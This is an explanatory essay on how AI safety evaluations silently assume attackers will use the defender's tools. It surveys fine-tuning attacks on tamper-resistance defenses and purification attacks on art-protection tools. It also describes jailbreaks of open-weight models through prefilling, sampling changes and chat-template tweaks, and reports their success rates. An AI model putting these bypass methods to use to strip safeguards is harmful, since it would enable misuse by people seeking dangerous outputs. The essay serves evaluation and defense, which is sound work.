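# Safety claims that assume the attacker uses the defender's own tools

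## What it means to assume the attacker's tools

In 2024 Domenic Rosati and colleagues released RepNoise, a training method meant to stop anyone from later retraining a language model to answer harmful questions. When they attacked the protected model with their own training script, it still refused more than 90% of such questions. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the attack with the widely used Hugging Face training script, and the protected model scored about as harmful as the same model without the protection.

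Both groups attacked the same file with the same data and learning rates. The main difference was the script, and outside a laboratory the attacker chooses the script. The 90% figure therefore applied only to attackers who train the way Rosati and colleagues did. Nobody had stated that limit, so readers had no reason to suspect it.

A *compliance assumption* is an unstated premise that the attacker will keep the settings, code, interface or training recipe the defender chose.

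Let T be the set of configurations that the testers tried, C the set of all configurations open to the attacker, and h(c) the harm an attack achieves under configuration c. The test shows that h(c) stays below some small bound ε for every c in T. Readers conclude that h(c) stays below ε for every c in C. That conclusion requires either that h barely changes outside T, which someone would have to show, or that the attacker stays inside T, which someone would have to enforce. If nobody has done either, and nobody mentions it, the claim rests on a compliance assumption. The attacker needs only one c with a high h(c), so testing many configurations gives little assurance if the tests omit the default in popular software.

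The assumption can extend beyond training scripts. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that recent defenses relied on the assumption that an attacker would teach a model new harmful behavior instead of drawing out behavior it already had. Two simple attacks that involve no training raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Developers make a simpler version of the same mistake when they release a model for download and report how often it refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study for its downloadable gpt-oss models, calls this a key flaw, since such tests cover only the released version and a determined attacker will modify it.

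### The vocabulary

A language model is a file of numbers called weights, plus code for running it. Training sets the weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on far less data than the original training. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters.

A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent misuse of a model or its outputs, whether built into the weights or added around them. The standard one is *refusal training*, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, typically through example answers and human ratings. Refusal training works by adjusting weights, so anyone else who can adjust them can undo it, and a few steps of fine-tuning may be enough. *Tampering* means changing a model's weights or internal activity after release. *Tamper resistance*, which RepNoise was meant to provide,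 is the degree to which a safeguard survives tampering that leaves the model useful, since an attacker gains nothing by wrecking the model. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse the techniques available at the time.

An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users reach a *hosted model* only through the provider's servers. The most important difference here is what the developer can still do after release, which Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate with two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. When an April 2025 update made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and outside evaluators found that it encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model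 that people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that after release the company can neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

The two categories overlap somewhat, because a cloud company can run an open-weight model for its customers, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out. Those customers are subject to the host's rules, but an attacker can avoid the rules by downloading the model.

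Two bundles of choices come up constantly. The *inference configuration* is everything chosen when a model is run: the chat template (the markers that separate the user's words from the model's), the system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation), the sampling settings (how the software picks each next word from the candidates) and any attached filters. It can change a safety result with no tampering at all. Qi and colleagues looked at TAR, a defense meant to strip a model of knowledge useful for bioweapons. Its designers asked multiple-choice questions without the chat template, read off which of four letters the model ranked highest, and got about 25%, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues wrapped the same questions in the model's standard chat template and had GPT-4o or a person read the full answer. Accuracy came out above 45%. (A second version of TAR no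 longer showed the jump.)

The *training recipe* is everything a developer chooses when fine-tuning a model: the data, code, optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), learning-rate schedule (how the size of those changes varies during training), number of steps and random seed. In the opening case, Qi and colleagues kept most of the recipe and changed the code.

A *threat model* is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they can access and change, and what resources they have. The threat model for RepNoise was roughly that the attacker has the weights, modifies them only by fine-tuning, and wants answers to harmful questions, while the defender can do nothing after release.

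An *evaluation harness* is the code and fixed choices (prompts, attacks, number of attempts and grading) used to score a model. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that produce the forbidden result. The *attack budget* is the training steps, queries, money or time the attacker is allowed. An *undefended reference* is the same model without the defense, attacked with the same recipe. Without one, nobody could have said whether the harmfulness of the attacked RepNoise model was high or low. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against the particular defense. Swapping in the Hugging Face script is not an adaptive attack, because many people would have used that script anyway.

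### Who controls what after release

Whether a compliance assumption is possible at all depends on who holds each control once the product is out.

| | Hosted model | Hosted fine-tuning service | Open weights | Published images or text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider stores them; the attacker's data change them | Attacker | Attacker picks the model |
| Chat template | Provider | Provider | Attacker | Attacker |
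| Sampling code | Provider; users set the options on offer | Provider; users set the options on offer | Attacker | Attacker |
| Filters | Provider | Provider | Attacker, who can delete them | Attacker |
| Training data | Provider | Attacker, subject to the provider's screening | Attacker | Attacker; the publisher controls only its own files, before release |
| Training code | Provider | Provider; users set the options on offer | Attacker | Attacker |
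| Number of attempts | Provider can cap them per account | Provider can cap them per account | Attacker, up to their computing budget | Attacker, up to their computing budget |

The provider can keep any item marked "Provider" in the table the same in real use as it was in the test. Items marked "Attacker" are chosen by the attacker, so a test that kept one of them fixed covered only one of many possible choices.

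The last column covers people who release files but no model. An artist might treat pictures with Glaze, a tool that adds faint changes meant to stop image generators from learning the artist's style. That protection weakened when other researchers fine-tuned with a different script. The artist can't control which script or model an attacker uses, or how many times the attacker tries.

In the fine-tuning column, the customer supplies the training data, which is easy to overlook because the provider still holds the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack through OpenAI's fine-tuning service that compromised a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) accepts that closed models have this problem too, but holds that removing safety training is "far cheaper and irreversible" when the weights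 are public. The claim about irreversibility is sound, but the claim about cost is less clear. For its own open-weight example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the paper says only that the computing cost was under $200. Both prices are upper limits, for different models and different attacks, so they can't show that either route is "far cheaper".

### Two older rules from security

This problem arose in security long before language models. In 1883 the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. One was that the system should not need to be secret, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should consider everything else public, including the algorithm. Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to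 change. Any secret is a point where the system can fail, so a designer should have few secrets and be able to replace each one.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, his 1949 mathematical treatment of ciphers, Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He considered this assumption pessimistic and hence safe, even if real codebreakers often don't know the system. He also thought it realistic in the long run, since one must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually. He added that the assumption gives away less than it seems to, because if a codebreaker can't tell which of three ciphers the sender used, one can count the choice of cipher as part of the key.

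Kerckhoffs's rule concerns what the attacker knows. With a cipher, that is most of the problem, because someone who intercepts a telegram can't change how the sender enciphered it. But someone who downloads a model controls the whole system that runs it, so they may know the recommended template and filter and use neither.

The rule about control comes from networked software, where a server must not trust checks that run on the user's machine. MITRE's *Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a server that accepts two commands, one to log in and one to change the address on an account. The official program always logs in first, so the server treats any address change as coming from a logged-in user. An attacker deletes the login step from the program and sends the address change alone. Both commands work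 as designed, but the server's designer had assumed that everyone would run the official program.

Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws*, give the general advice under the heading "Earn or give, but never assume, trust". The errors they list include believing that a user interface limits what a user can send, and that technical means can protect material once it is on a user's device. They acknowledge that obfuscation can delay a leak, but advise designers who must ship sensitive material to plan for its compromise. Open weights and images on a public website are material of this kind.

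*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003) is a pure case of assuming the attacker's tools. It was published as RFC 3514, an April Fools' document in the official series of internet standards. Bellovin observed that firewalls have trouble telling malicious packets of data from merely unusual ones, so he proposed using a spare bit in each packet's header to mark the difference. Harmless packets carry a 0, and attack programs must set the bit to 1 in the packets they send. Firewalls must drop every inbound packet marked 1 and must not drop the others.

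When tested on attackers who follow the standard, this defense is perfect, with no missed attacks and no false alarms. Its security depends entirely on the attacker's cooperation. The joke works because Bellovin states this premise under "Security Considerations", where he notes that everything depends on "the evil bit being set properly". The equivalent sentence is usually missing from AI safety papers, and the reader has to reconstruct it from an appendix on hyperparameters.

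### Limited threat models, secrets and weak attacks

Not every narrow or failed safety claim involves a compliance assumption.

A paper can explicitly limit the threat model behind its safety claim. The RepNoise paper assumes an attacker who only fine-tunes, which excludes pruning (deleting parts of the network), so breaking RepNoise by pruning doesn't refute its claim. The limit on learning rates is less clear. The paper reports tests over a narrow range and warns that high rates could break the defense, but it doesn't make that range part of the threat model. The threat model doesn't mention the training script at all.

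A defense that relies on secrecy assumes the attacker won't learn something. RepNoise did not rely on secrecy, since its developers had published the model, the code and the settings. The script that broke it was also public. A provider that hides a statistical watermark in generated text and keeps the detection key private does rely on a secret, but this is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle if the key is easy to replace.

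A weak attack is harder to distinguish from a compliance assumption. In a weak attack, the testers use a tool that a real attacker might use, but they use it badly or give up too soon. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much credit guardrails deserve for refusals, separates the question of whether an attack was strong enough from the question of what an evaluation may withhold from the adversary. It ties the second question to Kerckhoffs's principle. A compliance assumption also falls under the second question, because the test withholds a choice from the attacker.

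The RepNoise case has some of both. Before changing scripts, Qi and colleagues reran the original code with one alteration: they shuffled the training data, and did five runs with different random seeds. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model. That is a weak attack in the original test, since trying again was enough to beat the defense. Strictly, the seed belongs to the training recipe, but nobody picks a seed for its merits, and changing it amounts to another attempt. The original script also had an error that made it learn from prompts and filler as well as from the harmful answers. The Hugging Face version fixed this, and broke the defense more consistently. (It also picked words with some randomness when answering, where the original always took the likeliest, so the script wasn't quite the only thing that moved.)

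Testers need to distinguish a weak attack from a compliance assumption because the two require different fixes. They can strengthen a weak attack by working harder with the tools they already have, but to find a compliance assumption they have to list what they held fixed and ask who actually controls it.

### When the assumption does no harm

Suppose a developer claims only that customers who fine-tune a model on ordinary data won't accidentally remove its refusals. The developer openly assumes that customers are honest, so the claim doesn't cover sabotage. Qi and colleagues count this sort of protection as real progress, as long as its designers are clear about the threat model under which it is an improvement. A burglary rating for a safe similarly specifies the tools and the number of minutes it covers. Once the developer states the assumption about customers, it is part of the threat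 model, and buyers can decide whether that threat model fits their needs.

Enforcement goes further, because it makes the premise true. In the address-change example, MITRE recommends repeating on the server every check that the user's program performs. The attacker can still delete the login step, but the server now refuses the command. The check in the user's program is still worth keeping, because it catches honest mistakes early. If the server receives input that this check should have stopped, that is also a sign that somebody has altered the program. A provider that runs its output filter on its own servers can enforce it in the same way. But if the provider releases that filter alongside open weights, users can trivially disable it, as Casper and colleagues note, and there is no server to repeat the check.

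## How to find the assumption in a safety claim

Most safety claims are about every attack in some set, though often only implicitly. For example, "This tool stops people from imitating an artist's style" means that harm stays below some bound for every attack in a set A. The evidence covers only T, the attacks that the testers ran, so extending the claim from T to A often relies on a compliance assumption.

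It helps to list an attack's settings, such as the base model, the training script and the number of training steps. A typical evaluation varies two or three of them and leaves the rest, often including the script, at the defender's values.

The gap can close from either side. Testers can enlarge T by trying other scripts. The developer can shrink A, either by making other scripts impossible to use or by stating that the claim covers only one. An audit works out which of these to do for each setting:

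1. Write the claim with its "for every", including who the attackers are and what bound the claim promises.
2. List each setting that the evaluation held fixed. Read the code as well as the paper.
3. Ask who sets it after release.
4. Ask what enforces the tested value. A check on the provider's server does, but a default, a license or a habit does not.
5. Estimate what it costs an attacker to change the setting, in money, time, skill and damage to the result they want.
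6. Mark the setting to be tested, enforced or declared.

### Three tools that protect pictures

Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth are a good worked example because their designers tested them seriously and other researchers later tried what those tests left out. The attacker is a forger who fine-tunes an image generator on an artist's pictures. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that this takes as few as 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

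The usual target is a latent diffusion model, which has three main parts. An encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent. A denoiser learns to remove random noise from latents, guided by a caption. A decoder turns the cleaned latent back into a picture. Fine-tuning trains the denoiser to connect the artist's name with the latents of the artist's pictures.

All three tools add a faint change δ to a picture x before the artist publishes it. Glaze aims at the encoder. It makes a copy x′ of the picture in a clearly different style, then searches for the δ that minimizes

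‖E(x + δ) − E(x′)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(δ) − p, 0)

Here E is the encoder, LPIPS measures how visible a change is to people, p is the visibility allowed, and α sets the penalty for exceeding p. The picture looks almost the same to a person, but its latent resembles the other style, so the forger's model learns to connect the artist's name with that style.

*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) also pushes the latent toward a decoy, a dense pattern of the word "MIST". By default it combines this with a second term that raises the denoiser's error. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) protects photographs of people and targets only the denoiser. Since the forger will retrain the denoiser, the error has to survive that training. So the method fine-tunes a stand-in model, adjusts δ against it, trains the stand-in on the adjusted pictures and repeats. The defender's own training recipe is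 therefore part of both the defense and the test.

The artist fixes δ at publication, and the forger picks a fine-tuning method f afterwards. Protection needs a single δ that keeps harm low for every f, including methods that nobody has invented yet. A test with one fine-tuning script shows only that δ works for that f.

### The audit at work

Shan and colleagues report that Glaze succeeds more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against adaptive countermeasures, judged mainly by surveys of artists. They assume a strong forger who has the weights of public models, plenty of computing power and knowledge of the tool. In full, their claim is roughly that whenever a forger fine-tunes a public model on protected pictures, by any method and after any processing, at least 85% of artists will judge that the protection worked.

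The researchers varied the test conditions a good deal. The protection rate stayed above 90% when the forger and artist used different encoders, and was 87% when the artist had protected only a quarter of their work. It stayed above 85% when the forger added noise or compressed the pictures. The researchers also sent protected pictures to scenario.gg, a commercial imitation service whose methods they didn't know, and the service failed to imitate the artist's style. But they used their own fine-tuning script in the experiments they ran themselves.

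| Setting | What the tests did | Who sets it after release | What enforces it | Cost of changing it | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of δ at publication | Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth: several levels | Artist | The artist's own copy of the tool | Out of the forger's reach | Enforced |
| Image encoder | Glaze: three | Forger | Nothing | Free if a suitable model exists | Test |
| Training script and model version | Glaze: its own script, plus one commercial service | Forger | Nothing | A download | Test |
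| Training caption | Anti-DreamBooth: the default, then others | Forger | Nothing | A few keystrokes | Test |
| Processing before training | All three: a few kinds | Forger | Nothing | Seconds to minutes per picture | Test |
| Share of pictures protected | Glaze and Anti-DreamBooth: several | Artist for new work, nobody for old copies | Nothing, for old copies | A search for old copies | Declare |
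| Date of the attack | Methods of the time | Forger | Nothing | Waiting | Declare |

The auditor can use the cost column to decide which assumption to check first. Shan and colleagues put the cost of training Stable Diffusion, the most popular open image generator, at around $600,000, so few forgers will build a new base model to get around a perturbation. Liang and Wu rely on a similar deterrent. They observe that most fine-tuning methods leave the encoder unchanged, probably because retraining it would make the model worse. This is only a habit, but the loss of quality would discourage forgers from breaking it. Switching scripts takes no extra effort, since the forger needs some script anyway.

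Liang and Wu's results show how much the fine-tuning method can matter. They measured how closely generated pictures match the originals using a precision score, which was about 0.9 without protection. Against textual inversion, which learns a new word for the style and leaves the model's weights alone, their denoiser term lowered precision to 0.02, or to 0.18 if the forger first cropped and resized the pictures. Against DreamBooth, which retrains the model itself, the term lowered precision only to 0.38. When the pictures were also cropped and resized, precision was 0.96, so the protection no longer worked. Mist's default combination did better in that case, at 0.72, but that is still poor.

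Van Le and colleagues are unusually open about assuming that the defender knows the forger's base model, caption and placeholder word for the victim. They call this setting "convenient" and say it is practical because people often use the defaults in DreamBooth's code. They also tested cases where the defender lacks that knowledge. When the forger changed the placeholder word, the share of generated images with no detectable face fell from 63% to 34%, though the faces still didn't look much like the victim.

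### What a standard script did to Glaze

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, noticed that Glaze performed much worse in their tests than in its own paper, even before they tried to get around it. They asked Glaze's designers for the original script, which used DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper named version 2.1. Hönig and colleagues were using version 2.1 with a standard Hugging Face script, which they had tuned only on unprotected art.

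Both versions use the same image encoder, which is the component Glaze targets. The original script also produced worse imitations from unprotected pictures, and a weak imitation method makes any defense look more effective.

They then tested all 15 combinations of three tools and five imitation methods on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, with 18 training images each. One method was plain fine-tuning. The other four were designed to remove or counteract the perturbation, mostly by cleaning the pictures before training.

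For each of ten prompts, five paid annotators compared an image from the model trained on protected art with one from a model trained on the unprotected originals. They chose the better image for quality and, separately, for style. The success rate is the share of votes for the model trained on protected art. Because the comparison is with a model trained on unprotected art, a rate of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a rate near zero means it worked.

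| What the forger did | Glaze (quality / style) | Mist (quality / style) | Anti-DreamBooth (quality / style) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 22% / 31% | 9% / 19% | 12% / 22% |
| Added noise to the pictures | 30% / 35% | 21% / 35% | 21% / 31% |
| DiffPure (a diffusion model redraws the pictures) | 32% / 38% | 36% / 37% | 27% / 31% |
| IMPRESS++ (needs the model's weights) | 35% / 28% | 37% / 32% | 32% / 29% |
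| Noisy Upscaling (noise, then an upscaling model) | 39% / 42% | 43% / 44% | 45% / 44% |
| Best of the four for each image | 57% / 51% | 62% / 53% | 57% / 52% |

The top row isolates the fine-tuning setup. Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10% on this measure, and plain fine-tuning got two to three times that. Mist and Anti-DreamBooth held up better against plain fine-tuning but failed when the attacker processed the pictures first. An auditor who checked only the fine-tuning script would have caught the problem with Glaze and mostly missed the problems with the other two.

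The last row would probably exceed 50% even if protected and unprotected art were equally easy to imitate, because it compares the best of four attempts on protected art, chosen using the annotators' own votes, with a single attempt on unprotected art. But a real forger can also choose among attempts, and Noisy Upscaling comes close to 50% without that selection.

The annotators were not artists. Most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that would show the limits of these tools. The averages also hide large differences between artists. Against Glaze, Noisy Upscaling scored 12% on quality for one contemporary artist and 54% for another. Neither artist could have learned from the tool which of these results to expect.

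### The reply from Glaze, and later tools

The Glaze team confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, but objected that the attack removes detail along with the perturbation, especially in faces and textured art. In a test that partly answers this objection, Hönig and colleagues ran the same cleaning on unprotected originals by six artists. Annotators preferred the cleaned version 50% of the time for quality and 48.3% for style, so there was little loss on average. But two works per artist are too few to rule out real damage to some styles.

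In a similar earlier dispute, *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) argued that a previous cleaning method had little effect for artists the base model didn't already know. It is fair to expect an attack to work for such artists, and Noisy Upscaling did, with average success of 43.5% for contemporary artists and 42.2% for historical ones.

The Glaze team released version 2.1 in response. Hönig and colleagues accept that it protects against the specific attacks they describe, but everything artists published under earlier versions stays exposed. The Glaze team answered that antivirus software and spam filters are also imperfect but still useful, and that artists can update the tool and re-treat their pictures. This argument is reasonable for new work but weaker for old work, because an antivirus update protects the computer it is installed on, while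 a new version of Glaze can't change the copies a forger has already saved.

Later research follows the same pattern. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes earlier protections as largely ineffective when a forger cleans the pictures before fine-tuning, and proposes perturbations that attack the cleaning model instead. *BlurGuard* (2025), which protects pictures from AI editing, withstood seven cleaning methods that readily defeated its rivals. This makes T larger, but a forger may still use a method that wasn't tested.

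In 2025, researchers also presented a new attack, LightShed, which learns the patterns that Glaze and a related tool, Nightshade, add to pictures and then subtracts them. The two tools have been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. *Fragile by Design* (2025) found that newer defenses of the Anti-DreamBooth type were strong on untouched pictures but failed completely after cleaning at the default setting. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) broke protections by cleaning and editing the pictures with a different model from the one the defender had optimized against, which is the case in the encoder row of the audit.

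### Why whoever publishes first cannot adapt

The difficulty was known before any of these art tools existed. Fawkes and LowKey alter photographs of faces so that a facial-recognition system trained on them fails to recognize the person in later, unaltered photographs. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, describe the contest as a game in rounds. In each round, users publish altered photographs, and a company collects them and can train on everything it has so far.

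A user can switch to a better tool later but can't change the photographs the company already has. Faces change slowly, so those photographs stay useful for years. Once the company has a method that beats the old alterations, it can train on the old photographs and ignore the new ones. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an arms race.

One of the two strategies they tried for the company was to adapt to the tools. Anyone can run Fawkes and LowKey, so the company can alter some photographs itself and train a model to match altered faces with unaltered ones. Against an ordinary model, the tools raised the error rate for protected users to between 55% and 77%, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Protected users were no harder for the adapted model to recognize than anyone else.

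The company's other strategy was to wait for newer recognition models. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised errors only on the model its designers had used to compute the alterations. An April 2021 update caused a 100% error rate on its new target model and also worked against several older models, but it failed against MagFace, which had been published the month before. The error rate on the new target was 6% when a user had altered half their photographs with the old version and half with the new. LowKey withstood MagFace but failed against a model fine-tuned from OpenAI's CLIP. These tests used tidy datasets with one protected user at a time, which may have made the company's task easier.

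The side that moves second has the advantage. If people instead change how they look in front of the camera, the company must commit to a model first, and people can then adapt to it.

Shan and colleagues tested Glaze against the adaptive training method from this work and reported protection above 88%. That test added one known attack to T, but no test can add next year's attacks, so the date row in the audit can only be marked "declare". They declared this limit in the paper and on the Glaze website, where they describe the tool as "not a permanent solution".

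### How audits go wrong

The easiest mistake is to list only the settings the paper mentions. Someone auditing Glaze from its paper would have written down "Stable Diffusion 2.1" and never asked about 1.5. One clue was that the paper's training batch size of 32 exceeded the number of training pictures, since each set had at most 34 and a fifth were held back for testing. It is safer to follow the attacker's work from download to finished output, list every choice the attacker has to make, and then get the code or repeat the attack with a popular tool.

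Changing one setting at a time also misses attacks that depend on a combination of settings. Shan and colleagues tested added noise with a denoising tool, and compression with an upscaling model, and Glaze withstood both. Hönig and colleagues instead paired noise with the upscaling model, which had been trained on noisy images and could rebuild the picture cleanly. Testing k settings with m values each would take mᵏ combinations, which is too many to try, but an auditor can at least ask which tools were designed to work together.

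It is easy to mistake a tool's popularity for a constraint on the attacker. *StyleProtect* (Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, 2025) uses DreamBooth as the forger's method because it is the most widely used. This is a sensible place to start testing, but a forger who fails with DreamBooth can try something else.

Defenders can also go wrong by testing their own version of an attack. The Glaze team first tested Noisy Upscaling with their own implementation. When Hönig and colleagues shared their code, the Glaze team found that it produced better images and added the new results to their reply.

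An auditor should check a paper's numbers as well as its conclusion. Van Le and colleagues conclude that ordinary JPEG compression weakens Anti-DreamBooth only slightly, citing a general image-quality score that stayed poor for the forger. But the same table includes the measures that matter to someone worried about fake pictures of themselves. Moderate compression cut the share of images with no detectable face from 63% to 11%, compared with 7% with no defense. The score for resemblance to the victim also went most of the way back to its undefended level.

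An auditor can also be too suspicious. "The attacker could change this" can be written next to any setting, and a list of forty such entries is no use to anyone. If changing a setting means spending $600,000 on a new base model, or ruining the imitation, then stating the assumption in a sentence is usually enough. The testing budget should go to the settings an attacker can change without spending money or harming the imitation, especially those they would change without knowing a defense was there.

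## Testing refusals when the user runs the model

A developer may report that an open-weight model refuses nearly every harmful request on a standard benchmark. The testers got that result under one inference configuration, normally the one the developer recommends. Anyone who downloads the model can run it under a different configuration without changing the weights. The result therefore applies to misuse only if the model still refuses under other configurations, and often it doesn't.

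### How a request becomes an answer

When someone types a request, the software places it in the chat template after the system prompt and adds the marker that opens the model's turn. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer ends.

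The sampling settings determine how the software picks each token. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely token. Otherwise it draws at random, and the temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. If the model gives token i a score zᵢ, the token's probability at temperature T is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). Suppose only two first tokens are possible, and at T = 1 the one that begins a refusal has a 99% chance and the one that begins an agreeable answer has 1%. The odds of a refusal are then 99 to 1. At T = 2 they fall to √99 to 1, or about 10 to 1, so the agreeable opening comes up about 9% of the time.

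Whoever runs the software can also write the start of the model's answer, which researchers call prefilling. Normally, the first token the model generates comes from P(y₁ | x), where x is the formatted request. If the user supplies the first k tokens ŷ₁…ŷₖ, the first token the model generates comes from P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁…ŷₖ) instead.

A person running open weights controls all of these steps. *ChatBug* (2024) points out that a chat template sets a rigid format for the model, but users don't have to follow it. Some providers of hosted models also let customers write the start of the model's answer or require a particular output format.

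### Why the first few tokens matter

Changing the opening works because refusal training mostly affects the opening. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this *shallow safety alignment*. (Qi also led the later retest of RepNoise.)

Refusals usually begin with the same few words. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the chat version of Gemma-7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

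The researchers tested whether such an opening could make a model look safe by itself. They supplied the first words of a refusal to the base versions of both models, which had no refusal training. Without those words, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates were 2.1% and 1.0%. Four other refusal openings worked less well, but the rate never exceeded 16.4%. This makes sense, since people who begin by declining in ordinary text rarely go on to help. It also means that training can make a model look safe by teaching it to begin with a few words of refusal.

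To see whether training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions token by token. They collected harmful answers to the same instructions, fed them to both models, and at each position k measured

D_KL( P_chat(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

This quantity, the KL divergence, is zero when the two models give the same probabilities for the next token and grows as those probabilities differ more. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. So once a harmful answer has begun, the chat model predicts the rest much as the base model would.

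The usual training methods rarely train a model to refuse after it has started helping. People don't write example answers that start helping and then refuse. In reward-based training, graders score the model's own answers, and a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for them to penalize.

The problem for testers is easiest to see as a product. If h₁ is the first token of a harmful answer h, then

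P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

A refusal benchmark measures the probability that the model begins a harmful answer multiplied by the probability that it continues once it has begun. If training has pushed the first probability close to zero, the model will score very well however high the second is. But a user who writes the opening of the answer sets the first probability to 1. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced a harmful continuation 42.1% of the time, up from near zero. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

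The token-by-token measurements cover only two families of small models, but there is some support from elsewhere. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B began with the same four words. But it also reports that, on all seven models tested, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt to predict almost perfectly whether it would refuse. The models evidently detect that a request is one to refuse before they write anything, but this detection has only a shallow effect on the rest of the answer.

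### Results on older models

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that changes only the sampling settings. The attacker draws answers under many settings, so that eventually one does not begin with a refusal. When Qi and colleagues ran this attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, it succeeded on 84.3% of the requests that Huang and colleagues had used and 54.9% of the requests in Qi and colleagues' own set. These rates reflect repeated attempts as well as changed settings.

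In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) added one space to the end of the chat template and sent 100 harmful requests to each model.

| Model | Harmful answers, normal template | Harmful answers, one extra space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
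| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The researchers counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, which was right in 74 of the 80 cases they checked by hand. The likely cause is how models split text into tokens. A space is normally part of the same token as the word after it, but a space that forms its own token mostly comes before a number. The affected models therefore tended to start a numbered list instead of refusing. Llama 2 was not affected because it had apparently learned to begin every answer with a space.

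Lin and colleagues discovered all this through an error in another experiment, and they note that any engineer could make the same mistake. So this cell of the test grid matters even to developers who worry only about honest users.

System prompts can matter nearly as much. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) gives results for eight models under a default safety prompt and a shorter one. Mistral-Instruct v0.1 gave harmful answers to 31% of requests under the default prompt and 70% under the shorter one. Orca-2's rate fell from 22% to 5%, and Llama-2-chat's barely changed.

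The chat template has no consistent effect either. According to *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), using the template made attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct less successful and attacks on Qwen3-4B more successful. A tester therefore can't assume that the recommended configuration is either the safest or the most dangerous.

### Results on newer models

Developers have had time to deal with these problems. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models from six providers on 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used 23 strategies for writing the start of the model's answer, with five variants of each. As a control, they sent every request 115 times without writing the start of the answer, to match the number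 of tries.

On six large recent models, the best single strategy usually succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests. For nearly all of the models, at least one strategy worked on close to 100% of requests. The control was important for DeepSeek-R1 because its refusals were already weak. Without a supplied opening, it gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests.

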